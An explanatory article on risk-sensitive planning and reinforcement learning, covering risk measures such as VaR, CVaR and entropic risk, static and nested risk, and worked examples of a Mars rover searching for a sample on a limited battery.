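# Risk-sensitive planning and reinforcement learning

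## Why average performance is not enough, and how risk is measured

Risk-sensitive planning and reinforcement learning are ways of choosing a sequence of actions under uncertainty when rare bad outcomes should count for more than they do in an average. The subject developed across operations research, control engineering and finance. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) traces the underlying theory to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s and the name "risk-sensitive" to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson. Many of the risk measures now in use came later, from financial engineering, and *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (Royset, 2022) describes their spread to nearly all areas of engineering and applied mathematics.

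### Sequential decisions and their total cost

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a cost for each step, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, so a robot at a junction faces the same odds whether it got there quickly or slowly.

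A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, classifies policies by the information they use: the whole history, only the current state and time, or, for stationary policies, only the current state. In a standard discounted MDP, some stationary policy achieves the best average performance, so using the history brings no advantage. History often matters under risk criteria, because the best action can depend on how much cost the agent has already accumulated.

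Running a policy produces a stream of costs c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on. Their total is

Z = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, at most 1, gives later costs less weight. Z is a random quantity, because the transitions are random: the same policy from the same start can have a cheap run today and a ruinous one tomorrow. A risk-neutral planner looks only at the expected value E[Z]. Everything that follows concerns what else one might look at in the distribution of Z.

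In planning, the transition probabilities are known, and a good policy can be computed from them. In reinforcement learning, the agent or its designer has only samples, which come from a simulator or from experience in the world. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) describes reinforcement learning as a class of sampling-based methods for solving MDPs. When the samples come from the world, the agent's early mistakes do real damage, and limiting that damage is a separate problem called safe exploration.

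### When the average misleads

Suppose the owner of a machine can have it serviced before use. Under plan A, the owner pays 8 for the service, which rules out a breakdown. Under plan B, the owner skips the service and pays nothing with probability 0.9, or 50 for a breakdown with probability 0.1. Plan B has the lower expected cost, 5 compared with 8.

For an owner of a thousand such machines that fail independently, the lower average is reason enough to choose plan B. It costs about 5,000 in total, with a standard deviation of about 474, while plan A costs 8,000. The average is a good guide here because good and bad luck nearly cancel out across the machines. With only one machine, nothing cancels out, and the owner who chooses plan B pays either 0 or 50, never the average of 5.

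Irreversible failure is worse still, because it prevents the later runs that the average includes. If a breakdown closes the business, an owner who follows plan B has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, about 35%, of still trading after ten runs. The owner will probably not complete the many runs over which the average is taken.

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be content to hear that her autonomous car does not crash on average. They criticize planning only for the worst case just as strongly, because a car that had to rule out every possible crash would stay in the garage. Most researchers who study risk measures are looking for a usable criterion between these two extremes.

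For a single well-understood accident, averaging seems to be adequate if the accident's cost is set correctly, and correcting that cost is the simplest fix. If a breakdown is worse than its assigned cost of 50, the cost can be raised, and above 80 plan B has the worse average as well. Expected utility theory generalises this by passing outcomes through a curve before averaging them. Majumdar and Pavone argue, however, that adjusting costs by hand soon becomes "cost function hacking" and can lead a robot to behave irrationally. Utility curves are also harder to use when harm builds up over many steps. *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk* (Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib, 2026) explains that applying a curve to each step's reward keeps the calculation easy but changes what the planner is optimising, while applying it to the total generally destroys the step-by-step structure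 that made the calculation easy.

People also do not rank gambles by their means. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz compare a 5% chance of 1,000 with a certain 50. The expected values are equal, but most people take the certain 50. A designer who wants a machine to share this preference needs a criterion other than E[Z], though the example does not prove that a machine should share it.

### Measures of risk

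A risk measure turns the whole distribution of Z into one number, written ρ(Z). With costs, a larger number is worse.

**Variance**, the average squared distance from the mean, E[(Z − E[Z])²], is the oldest candidate for measuring risk. Planners usually minimise the mean plus a multiple of the variance, rather than the variance alone. The tutorial *Risk-Averse Decision Making and Control* points out that a penalty on variance also penalises the upside. A run that goes much better than expected raises the variance, just as one that goes much worse does.

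**Value-at-risk**, or VaR, is the cost level that Z exceeds with probability at most α:

VaR(Z) = min{z : P(Z > z) ≤ α}

The tail fraction α is the share of worst outcomes under examination. At α = 0.15, plan B has a VaR of 0 because the chance of a loss above 0 is only 0.1. The VaR would still be 0 if that loss were five million instead of 50.

**Conditional value-at-risk**, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst α share of outcomes. A formula that also suits computers is

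CVaR(Z) = min over w of { w + (1/α) E[max(Z − w, 0)] }

and a value of w that achieves the minimum is the VaR. At α = 1 the CVaR equals the mean, and as α shrinks towards 0 it climbs to the maximum cost.

*Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (2002) gives the general rule that CVaR is a weighted average of VaR and the losses exceeding it. The worst 15% of plan B's outcomes comprise the 10% that cost 50 and another 5% that cost 0, so its CVaR is (0.10 × 50 + 0.05 × 0) / 0.15, or 33.3. Textbooks often describe CVaR as the average of the costs beyond VaR, which is correct only for continuous distributions and would give 50 for plan B. In *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) stress that distributions with positive probability on single values are common in practice, since models built from scenarios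 or finite samples always produce them.

**Entropic risk** averages an exponential of the cost and then takes a logarithm to get back to units of cost:

(1/β) log E[exp(βZ)]

The parameter β sets the aversion to risk. At β = 0.1, a cost of 50 enters the average as e⁵, about 148, while a cost of 0 enters as 1. This raises the entropic risk of plan B to about 27.6. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show that for small β the measure is close to the mean plus β/2 times the variance. When the tail is long, this approximation quickly becomes less accurate as β grows. For plan B, it gives 6.1 at β = 0.01, where the true value is 6.3, and 16.3 at β = 0.1, where the true value is 27.6.

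**The worst case** is simply the largest cost that can occur, here 50. It takes no account of how likely that cost is.

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan with the lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8 | 5 | B |
| Variance | 0 | 225 | A |
| VaR, α = 0.15 | 8 | 0 | B |
| CVaR, α = 0.15 | 8 | 33.3 | A |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | 8 | 27.6 | A |
| Worst case | 8 | 50 | A |

A measure's parameter setting matters as much as the choice of measure. Plan A ranks higher under CVaR for every α below 0.625, and plan B ranks higher above that. With entropic risk, the ranking switches at a β of about 0.02. Plan B's VaR is 0 for any α from 0.1 upwards but jumps to 50 just below 0.1, so a tiny change in a parameter probably chosen by convention reverses the decision.

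Of the two adjustable tail-sensitive measures, CVaR has the parameter that is easier to explain to an outsider. Its α can be described as "the worst 5% of runs", whereas β is a number per unit of cost, and Chow and colleagues remark that selecting it is often challenging. However, a small α can require more samples when the agent must learn from them. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) bounds the number of samples needed for one such learning problem. The bound grows with 1/α², so halving α quadruples it.

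Mean and CVaR can also rank plans differently in sequential problems. Mirzanejad and colleagues describe an agent that can invest in protection and proceed cautiously, for a total reward of 20 with probability 0.99 and −110 otherwise, or skip protection and proceed aggressively, for 40 with probability 0.9 and −100 otherwise. The aggressive plan has the higher mean, 26 against 18.7, but its average reward over the worst tenth of outcomes is −100, against 7 for the cautious plan. Mirzanejad and colleagues nonetheless consider CVaR too pessimistic for many uses, because it summarises only the tail. Their objection has merit. If plan B cost 40 in the ordinary case instead of 0, its CVaR at α = 0.1 would still be 50, although the owner would now lose money on every run.

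### What a sensible measure should satisfy

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a risk measure should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. Majumdar and Pavone applied the idea to robots by imagining a Robot Certification Agency that requires a deposit ρ(Z) from the owner before a robot may operate. The four properties are then rules for setting a reasonable deposit.

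- **Monotonicity.** If Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′). A robot that is never more expensive than another needs no larger deposit.
- **Translation invariance.** ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c for any constant c. A certain extra fee of 3 adds exactly 3 to the deposit.
- **Positive homogeneity.** ρ(λZ) = λρ(Z) for any λ ≥ 0. Counting in cents instead of euros multiplies the deposit by 100 and changes nothing else.
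- **Subadditivity.** ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). Pooling two risks never calls for more than the two separate deposits together.

The mean, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all four. Mean plus variance breaks the first, which is alarming in a measure that so many engineers use. Majumdar and Pavone give two controllers and four equally likely disturbances. One controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the other costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first is never worse and sometimes better, yet its mean plus variance is 3.75 and the other's is 3.4375, so a robot that minimises this sum chooses the worse controller. (Their table credits mean-variance with none of the four axioms. That is too harsh, since adding a constant leaves the variance alone and translation invariance therefore holds.)

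VaR violates the pooling axiom. Suppose the owner runs two machines under plan B that break down independently. Each has a VaR of 0 at α = 0.15. Together they cost 0 with probability 0.81, 50 with probability 0.18 and 100 with probability 0.01. The probability of a nonzero cost is 0.19, which exceeds α, so the VaR of the pair is 50, and pooling raises the total deposit from 0 to 50. With CVaR, the separate deposits add up to 66.7. For the pair, the worst 15% consists of the 1% that cost 100 and 14% that cost 50, which averages 53.3. Pooling therefore lowers the total deposit, consistent with the axiom.

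This defect has practical consequences in banking. In a talk with the same title as the paper he co-wrote, *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Heath warned that using VaR can discourage diversification. A firm that must keep its VaR low has a reason to hold risks of rare, large losses separately, each with a probability just under the VaR threshold. In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk. Majumdar and Pavone cite this change as a sign of how influential the axioms had become.

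Entropic risk satisfies monotonicity and translation invariance but fails the other two. The entropic risks of two independent machines, 27.6 each, add up to 55.1 (summed before rounding). If the two machines always fail together, the pair costs 100 with probability 0.1 and its entropic risk is 77.0, so doubling the cost more than doubles the risk. Whether that is a fault depends on the application. An owner who can absorb a loss of 50 but not one of 100 may find 77.0 a better measure of the risk than 55.1. The dependence on units is a nuisance, though, because anyone who switches from euros to cents must rescale β or end up with a different policy.

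The pooling axiom has critics. Rau-Bredow (2019), in *Bigger Is Not Always Safer*, argues that bank mergers can create extra risk, for instance through higher payouts from deposit insurance. Majumdar and Pavone give an example closer to planning, in which a humanoid robot's cost is the sum of a penalty for leaning and a penalty for looking away from its target. The robot cannot perform one task without the other, so it is unclear what "two separate deposits" would mean. Coherence is a good test for risk measures in high-level decisions where risks can offset each other, but the argument for it is weaker elsewhere.

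### Measuring risk once or at every step

In a sequential problem there is still a choice of when to apply the measure. Static risk applies it once, from the starting point, to the total cost of the run. Nested risk applies it again at every step, to the immediate cost plus the risk value of what follows:

c₀ + ρ(c₁ + ρ(c₂ + ρ(c₃ + …)))

Other names for the static form are "root-level" and "non-recursive", and for the nested form "recursive", "iterated" and "dynamic".

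Static and nested CVaR can give different answers for the same distribution of total cost. Suppose that under plan B a warning light comes on with probability 0.2, and that a machine with its light on breaks down half the time. The overall chance of a breakdown is still 0.1, and the static CVaR at α = 0.15 is still 33.3. The nested CVaR is calculated backwards from the end. Once the light is on, the worst 15% of outcomes are all breakdowns, so the CVaR at that point is 50. At the start, there is a 0.2 probability of reaching this value of 50, so the worst 15% of outcomes all have a value of 50. The nested CVaR is therefore 50, equal to the worst case, only because the uncertainty is resolved in two steps.

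This is why nested risk has a reputation for caution. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, call it very conservative, in the sense that the worst can happen at each time step. Mortensen and Talebi criticize both static and nested criteria. A static criterion may let the agent enter high-risk states as long as the run as a whole stays within bounds, which would be unacceptable in many safety-critical applications, while a nested criterion may restrict the agent more than the application warrants.

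In exchange, nested risk measures are consistent over time. Under a static measure, a plan can be unacceptable at the start but acceptable after the first step, whichever way that step turns out. Majumdar and Pavone construct such a case for CVaR at α = 2/3, which averages the worst two-thirds of outcomes, and a small example shows how this happens. A fair coin leads to one of two states. In the first, the final cost is 10, −10 or −10 with equal probability (negative costs are gains), and in the second it is 1, −1 or −1. The CVaR is 0 in either state. From the start there are six equally likely outcomes, the worst four are 10, 1, −1 and −1, and the static CVaR is 2.25. A planner who accepts only plans with a CVaR of 0 or less would reject this one, even though it is certain to be acceptable after the coin toss. The nested value is 0, lower than the static one, so nesting does not make every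 plan look riskier.

Consistency also makes the computation easier. Dynamic programming calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, and nested risk preserves this recursion. Static risk generally breaks it, and restoring it requires a technique such as state augmentation, which adds a variable like the cost so far to the state. Majumdar and Pavone recommend nested risk for sequential tasks but concede that the resulting number is harder to interpret. A mission director can make use of the average of the worst 5% of missions, but not of a CVaR of a CVaR of a CVaR.

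### Risk as objective and risk as constraint

A designer can minimise risk directly, or seek the best average performance that keeps risk under a limit. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* minimises the CVaR of total cost. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* instead gives algorithms that minimise an expected cost while keeping the CVaR of a second cost, which may measure something different, below a tolerance.

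In the machine example, minimising CVaR at α = 0.15 selects plan A. Minimising the mean subject to a CVaR of at most 40 selects plan B, because both plans meet the limit and B has the lower mean. With a limit of 30, only plan A qualifies. With a limit of 5, neither plan does, whereas minimising CVaR always selects a plan. The constrained form suits cases where the limit is set externally, such as by a regulation or a budget, but it doesn't favour safer policies among those that meet the limit.

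A constraint on VaR is a chance constraint, which requires that a bad event have at most a stated probability. For example, plan B meets the constraint that the cost exceeds 20 with probability at most 0.15. Chance constraints ignore how bad the event is, so Majumdar and Pavone consider them suitable for yes-or-no events such as hitting an obstacle, but unsuitable where costs vary in size. A standard constrained MDP limits only the expected value of the second cost.

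### Chance in the world and ignorance of the model

So far the probability of 0.1 has been a known property of the machine, but it could instead describe the owner's ignorance. Suppose the factory makes one batch in ten defective, every machine from a defective batch breaks down, and no others do. The owner of a single machine still faces a bill of 50 with probability 0.1. For the owner of a thousand machines from one batch, breakdowns no longer average out across machines. Either all of them break down and the bill is 50,000, or none do and the bill is 0.

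*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of uncertainty formally. It treats the transition probabilities themselves as random, averages over the randomness within a run, and applies the risk measure only to the variation between possible models. An owner who knows that each machine fails independently with probability 0.1 faces one model with an expected cost of 5, so any risk measure that leaves a fixed cost unchanged gives 5. An owner who does not know which batch the machines came from faces an expected cost of 50 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and the CVaR at α = 0.15 is 33.3. Robust MDPs, the subject of Grand-Clément's notes, take the worst case over a set of plausible models regardless of how likely each one is, and would give 50.

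The two kinds of uncertainty also have different remedies. Testing one machine from the batch completely removes the second owner's uncertainty but doesn't help the first owner predict whether the next machine will fail. The two kinds are still mathematically related, because every coherent risk measure equals the expected cost under the worst probability distribution in some set. For CVaR, that set has a simple form.

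### Costs, rewards and the meaning of α

Papers in this field differ on two conventions that affect whether their numbers can be compared directly. Majumdar and Pavone work with costs, so the dangerous tail is the upper one. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz work with rewards, as do Mirzanejad and colleagues, so the dangerous tail is the lower one. Even these last two papers differ on the sign of CVaR. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz define it as a loss, so a larger value is worse, while Mirzanejad and colleagues report it on the reward scale, where −100 is worse than 7.

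The symbol α can cause more serious errors, because papers define it in opposite ways. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, the formula for CVaR contains the factor 1/α, which makes α the tail fraction, although the text calls it a confidence level. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, which has the same first author, the factor is 1/(1 − α), so a cautious setting is 0.95 instead of 0.05. That paper also describes CVaR as the average of the worst α-fraction of losses, which contradicts its formula. Confusing the two conventions can change the result greatly. For plan B, the average over the worst 5% of outcomes is 50, while the average over the worst 95% is 5.3, barely more than the mean.

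## A rover searching for a sample on one battery charge

A rover looking for a rock sample on Mars has to make several choices in a row on one battery charge, whereas the machine owner in the previous section made a single choice between two plans. Satellite images show where the sample might be and how far apart the sites are, but not how much power the extraction will take. The rover finds that out at the site, after using power to get there.

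This kind of problem is called stochastic physical search. An agent wants one item, which several sites may be able to supply. Traveling and obtaining the item draw on the same budget. The agent knows how much of the budget it would use to travel between any two sites. For each site, it also has a probability distribution over the amount needed to obtain the item there, but it learns the actual amount only on arrival. A long search can therefore leave the agent at a site that has the item, without enough of the budget left to obtain it.

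The shared budget distinguishes this problem from similar, better-known ones. In prize-collecting versions of the travelling salesman problem, the route may have a maximum length, but travelling further never makes a prize harder to pick up. Economists' models of search usually assume that inspecting an option costs the same at every stage, whereas the energy a rover needs to inspect a site depends on where the rover is.

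Aumann, Hazon and colleagues introduced the problem in *Physical Search Problems Applying Economic Search Models* (2008) with three objectives: the lowest expected cost, the highest probability of success on a given budget, and the smallest budget for a given probability of success. Hazon, Aumann and colleagues covered it more fully in a journal paper, *Physical search problems with probabilistic knowledge* (2013), which adds teams with private budgets and self-interested agents. Their efficient algorithms were for sites along a line.

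In *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Risk-Aware Stochastic Physical Search* (2017), Brown, Hudack and colleagues moved to maps on which the rover can drive directly between any two sites and no detour beats the direct route. They dropped the expected-cost objective and called what remained "risk-aware". They did so because the mission happens only once, and the same reasoning applied to the owner of a single machine.

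### Two sites and a battery of 7

In Brown and colleagues' example, the rover starts at a point o and has two candidate sites, s1 and s2. Driving from o to s1 uses 1 unit of battery, from o to s2 uses 2, and between the sites uses 2.

| Site | Cheap case | Expensive case |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0, probability 0.5 (sample readily accessible) | 10, probability 0.5 (needs a laser) |
| s2 | 5, probability 0.8 (needs a drill) | 10, probability 0.2 (needs a laser) |

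Suppose first that the battery is unlimited and only the average energy use matters. A rover that visits s1 first uses 1 unit of energy to drive there. Half the time, collecting the sample at s1 takes no energy. Otherwise it takes 10 units, and the rover uses less on average by driving on to s2. The drive takes 2 units and collecting the sample there takes an average of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6, for a total of 8. The expected energy use is therefore 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.

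A rover that visits s2 first uses 2 units of energy to get there. With probability 0.8, taking the sample uses another 5. Otherwise it would use 10, so the rover does better to drive on to s1, which takes 2 for the journey and an average of 5 for the sample. The expected total is 2 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 7.4, so s1 is the better first stop on average.

With a battery of 7 units, a rover that visits s1 first arrives with 6 units and succeeds only in the free case, with probability 0.5. Driving on to s2 leaves 4 units, one short of the lowest cost there, so the second visit cannot succeed. If the rover visits s2 first, it arrives with exactly 5 units and succeeds with probability 0.8. If that fails, it still reaches s1 with 3 units, enough for the free case. Both attempts fail with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the rover succeeds with probability 0.9. Visiting s1 first has the lower average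 cost, but it fails with probability 0.5, five times as often as visiting s2 first.

The gap depends on the size of the battery. With 8 units, a rover that starts at s1 reaches s2 with 5 units left, and either order succeeds with probability 0.9. With 11, it can go to s1 and supply even the higher amount of energy required, so success is certain. The example shows that averages can be badly misleading near a threshold, but not that they mislead for every battery size.

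Expected cost has a second problem if the sample may not exist. Brown and colleagues replace both costs of 10 with infinity, to represent a site where the rover cannot obtain the sample no matter how much energy it uses. Each site then has an infinite cost with probability 0.1, so every plan has an infinite expected cost and expected cost cannot rank them. The success probabilities on a battery of 7 stay at 0.5 and 0.9, because a cost of 10 already exceeded the battery's charge.

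An engineer who prefers averages can still use them by counting a failed run as a finite number F of battery units. With a battery of 7, the average use is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5F when starting at s1 and 0.8 × 7 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1F when starting at s2. The second is lower whenever F exceeds 13.75. Any realistic value for a lost Mars mission is far above that, so minimising the average and maximising the probability of success lead to the same choice here. Maximising the probability of success doesn't require anyone to choose F, but it ignores everything else about a run, so one that ends with 6 units in the battery counts the same as one that ends with none.

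### Fixing the budget or fixing the risk

Brown and colleagues state two versions of the problem. In Max-Probability, the planner is given a budget and looks for the route most likely to succeed. In Min-Budget, the planner is given a required probability of success and looks for the route that needs the smallest starting budget.

Both versions use the same formula. Let a route visit k sites in order, let bᵢ be the starting budget minus all travel up to the i-th site, and let fᵢ(b) be the probability that the item costs more than b there. Then

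P(success) = 1 − f₁(b₁) × f₂(b₂) × … × fₖ(bₖ)

The cost of the item never reduces the budget for later sites, because the rover pays it only once and then stops.

A route fixed in advance is as good as one that adapts to what the rover finds. If a site requires more energy than the rover has left, it always will, so the rover can rule that site out. This is not true of the expected-cost version, where the best move may be to return to a site whose energy requirement is already known.

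The multiplication assumes that costs at different sites are independent, which is a strong assumption about geology. If the rock at s2 is hard only when the rock at s1 is also hard, the s2-first route fails whenever the rock at s2 is hard. Its probability of success then falls from 0.9 to 0.8. Brown and colleagues leave dependent costs to future work.

The smallest budget that suffices with probability 0.95 is the value-at-risk (VaR) of the total cost at a tail fraction of 0.05, so a Min-Budget planner chooses the route with the lowest VaR. This suits a task that either succeeds or fails, such as bringing back a sample when nothing else is at stake.

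Sometimes the vehicle must also return safely, as an aircraft must. Brown and colleagues handle this by adding the cost of the journey home to the cost of the item at each site. But the adjusted costs alone reserve fuel only for a run that succeeds. An aircraft that fails at every site could still run out of fuel on the last leg, and the formula would count that as an ordinary failure.

VaR also changes in jumps, and so does the trade-off between the battery budget and the probability of success. In a second example, driving uses 10 units of charge from o to s1, 20 from o to s2, and 15 between s1 and s2. Collecting the sample at s1 uses 20 units with probability 0.3 and 70 otherwise. At s2, it uses 15 units with probability 0.4 and 65 otherwise.

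| Starting budget | Highest probability of success | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.3 | s1 |
| 35 | 0.4 | s2 |
| 40 | 0.58 | s1, then s2 |
| 80 | 1 | s1 |

Five extra units of budget change the rover's first stop from s1 to s2, and another five change it back to s1. The success probability then doesn't improve until the budget reaches 80. Raising the required probability from 0.58 to 0.6 means doubling the battery, which a mission director would surely want to know before setting the requirement.

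This is a reason to compute the whole table, which Hudack, Gemelli and colleagues do in *Multiobjective Optimization for the Stochastic Physical Search Problem* for a simpler version where the item is either free or absent at each site. Their application is a surveillance aircraft looking for mobile anti-satellite weapons, where a human decision maker may prefer to see the options before setting a limit. Their method builds routes one site at a time and discards any route that another beats on both cost and risk. On small random maps, it ran orders of magnitude faster than exhaustive search. They also tried a shortcut that takes the single route with the lowest expected cost and cuts it off at different points. As the sites' chances of having the item became more unequal, their method became more accurate, while the shortcut's accuracy barely changed. When those chances differ a lot, a long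 drive to a promising site can be worthwhile, and no single route covers all the good compromises between cost and risk.

### How the layout affects the difficulty

With 20 sites there are 20 × 19 × … × 1 possible orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which is too many to try them all. Whether a faster method exists depends on how the sites are laid out.

When the sites lie on a line, the rover only chooses between the next unexplored site on the left and the next one on the right. If the number of different possible costs is fixed, this case can be solved by algorithms whose running time grows polynomially with the number of sites. Hazon, Aumann and Kraus, summarizing the 2008 results in *Collaborative Multi Agent Physical Search with Probabilistic Knowledge*, report that some of the line problems remain hard if that number is not fixed.

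Max-Probability and Min-Budget are NP-complete even on trees, where roads branch but never form a loop. No known algorithm is fast on every instance, and finding one would also give fast algorithms for a large class of other famous problems. Both problems are also NP-complete on general graphs, including planar ones, where no two roads cross. The expected-cost version is NP-hard on general graphs too, so switching to it does not avoid the difficulty.

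The minimum budget is easy to compute when success must be certain and all costs are finite. The rover must then reach some site with enough power left for the highest possible cost there. For each site, the planner adds the shortest distance and the highest cost, then takes the smallest sum. In the first rover example, the sums are 1 + 10 and 2 + 10, so the budget is 11, as found above. Requiring 99% success can therefore take far more computation than requiring 100%.

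Planning for a team of rovers also involves scheduling, because a rover too low on power to extract a sample can still drive to a site, measure how much energy extraction would take, and call a rover with more charge. For sites on a line, Hazon, Aumann and Kraus give polynomial algorithms for any fixed number of communicating rovers. For rovers that cannot communicate, their Max-Probability algorithm works with any number, but Min-Budget becomes hard again when battery sizes may differ and the number of rovers is not fixed.

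### Finding the best route exactly

Brown and colleagues first write each version as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers and every formula is linear, so that off-the-shelf software can solve it. For each pair of sites, a variable equal to 0 or 1 records whether the rover drives that leg. Each site also has a variable for the budget on arrival and another for the logarithm of the probability of failure there. Logarithms turn the product in the success formula into a sum, which keeps it linear.

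The failure probability changes in steps, which complicates the program. If obtaining the item takes 3 units of charge with probability 0.7 and 10 units with probability 0.3, the rover always fails if it has less than 3 units left, fails with probability 0.3 if it has at least 3 but less than 10, and never fails if it has 10 or more. For each interval, the program needs two extra 0-or-1 variables that indicate whether the remaining charge lies below or above it. It also needs constraints that forbid disconnected loops, and the number of these constraints grows exponentially with the number of sites.

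The second method, a branch-and-bound search, builds routes site by site and abandons any partial route that cannot lead to the best answer. For Min-Budget, the starting budget is unknown and has infinitely many possible values, so the algorithm works with ranges of budgets. For each partial route, it records the sites so far, the range in which the remaining budget lies, and the probability that every attempt so far has failed.

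To extend the route, the algorithm subtracts the energy needed to reach the next site from both ends of the range of remaining charge, then splits the new range at the possible amounts of energy needed to collect the sample there. The probability of failure at that site is constant within each piece, so the algorithm multiplies it by the failure probability for the route so far. The smallest starting charge for a piece is its lower end plus the energy used for all travel so far.

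Two rules prune the search. The first discards a partial route that already needs at least as much budget as the best complete solution found so far. This is safe because extending a route never lowers the budget it needs. The second assumes, over-optimistically, that the rover could reach each remaining site directly with the top of its current range, minus the least that any leg into that site uses. If the probability of failure is still too high, the rule discards the route because no real extension can succeed.

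The second example applies both rules. The required probability of success is 0.95, so the probability of failure can be at most 0.05.

1. The algorithm tries s1 first. The costs there split the budget on arrival into three ranges: below 20, from 20 to 70, and 70 or more.
2. In the top range the item is affordable whatever its cost. The rover needs 70 on arrival plus 10 for the journey, so 80 becomes the best solution so far.
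3. In the middle range the first attempt fails with probability 0.7. The rover would reach s2 with less than 55, where the attempt fails with probability 0.6. The product is 0.42, far above 0.05, and the look-ahead rule removes this branch. It removes the bottom range in the same way.
4. The algorithm then tries s2 first, with ranges below 15, from 15 to 65, and 65 or more. The look-ahead rule removes the lower two. The top range needs at least 65 + 20 = 85, which is more than 80, so the budget rule removes it.
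5. Nothing is left to explore, and 80 is optimal.

Max-Probability is simpler because the starting budget is fixed. The algorithm tracks a single number instead of a range and stops early if it finds a route that cannot fail.

Brown and colleagues compared branch and bound with the mixed-integer program on random maps with 2 to 9 sites, using 20 maps of each size. They ran the mixed-integer program with SCIP, a general-purpose solver, on a public optimisation server, and report that it took drastically longer on average than branch and bound. Different hardware may explain a little of the gap, but they considered the result clear enough to drop SCIP from all later experiments.

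### Where the hard instances lie

Branch and bound still takes exponential time in the worst case. On random maps with 5 to 50 sites, its running time for Min-Budget grew exponentially with the number of sites, and grew faster when the required probability of success was higher. The budget the rover needs falls as the number of sites grows, because there is a better chance that one of them is close and takes little energy to sample.

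Max-Probability took longest to solve at intermediate starting budgets, roughly 20 to 40 when travel and item costs were drawn uniformly between 1 and 100. Running times were shorter at lower budgets because the rover can reach so few sites that there is little to compare, and at higher budgets because the search soon finds a route that cannot fail and stops. Brown and colleagues liken the pattern to constraint satisfaction, where problems with very few or very many constraints are also easy.

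Random maps of this kind make the algorithm look better than it is, because they often contain a nearby site that almost guarantees success. Brown and colleagues therefore built a harder set in which obtaining the item at each site either takes a single finite amount of energy, with a probability of at most 0.5, or is impossible. No route is then certain to succeed, and the peak moves to larger budgets. To achieve the highest success probability the map allows, the rover must be prepared to visit every site, so the task becomes a travelling salesman problem.

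Checking the look-ahead rule takes time proportional to the square of the number of sites, and on maps with 40 sites and two possible costs per site, the search ran faster without it. The rule helped on the hardest instances, such as those with budgets between 200 and 400 in the harder set, and on maps with many possible costs per site.

### How close the shortcuts come

For larger maps, the planner has to accept a route that may not be the best. Both versions are easy to solve once the order of the sites is fixed, so a heuristic only has to search for a good order. With the order fixed, the time to solve Max-Probability grows linearly with the number of sites, and the time to solve Min-Budget grows quadratically.

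Brown and colleagues test a greedy rule and a local search. Under the greedy rule for Min-Budget, the rover next visits the site with the lowest ratio of travel plus item cost to probability of success. In the first rover example, it picks s1, whose ratio is (1 + 0) / 0.5 = 2, compared with 8.75 for s2. Visiting s1 first requires a budget of 8 for a success probability of 0.9, although 7 would be enough. The local search starts from a random order or the greedy one, then repeatedly swaps two sites and keeps any swap that helps.

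The table gives the average gap from the optimum over 100 random maps with finite costs. The Min-Budget runs required a success probability of 0.99, and the Max-Probability runs had a budget of 30.

| Problem and number of sites | Greedy | Local search, random start | Local search, greedy start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Budget, 20 | 44.3% | 42.3% | 28.2% |
| Min-Budget, 50 | 83.1% | 86.1% | 51.2% |
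| Min-Budget, 100 | 84.1% | 84.8% | 56.1% |
| Max-Probability, 20 | 31.2% | 33.8% | 29.3% |
| Max-Probability, 50 | 21.2% | 27.0% | 19.5% |
| Max-Probability, 100 | 10.2% | 16.5% | 8.7% |

Brown and colleagues describe the heuristic solutions as close to optimal. That is fair for Max-Probability on 100 sites, but not for Min-Budget, where even the best of the three methods gives a battery 56% larger than necessary. That much excess is a serious problem on a spacecraft. They also conclude that greedy solutions do poorly compared with local search, yet the greedy rule beats local search from a random start in five of the six rows.

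The optimum could not be computed on the harder set, which had up to 5,000 sites, so the heuristics were compared with the best of many random orders. For Min-Budget, local search again did better from a greedy start than from a random one. For Max-Probability, the greedy start made the results worse. With a budget of 100 and 100 sites, local search improved on the random orders by 24.9% from a random start but by only 20.2% from a greedy one, apparently because the search got stuck near the greedy solution. At a budget of 600 and 5,000 sites, the choice of start hardly mattered, since random orders already succeeded with an average probability of 0.9991.

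None of these heuristics has a guarantee. Hazon, Gonen and Kleb (2018) provide a guarantee for Max-Probability in *Approximation and Heuristic Algorithms for Probabilistic Physical Search on General Graphs*. They translate the problem into Deadline-TSP, in which a traveller collects a prize at each place reached before its deadline. The prize at a site is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the item is available there, and the deadline is the budget minus the item's cost. A site with several possible costs becomes several places at the same location.

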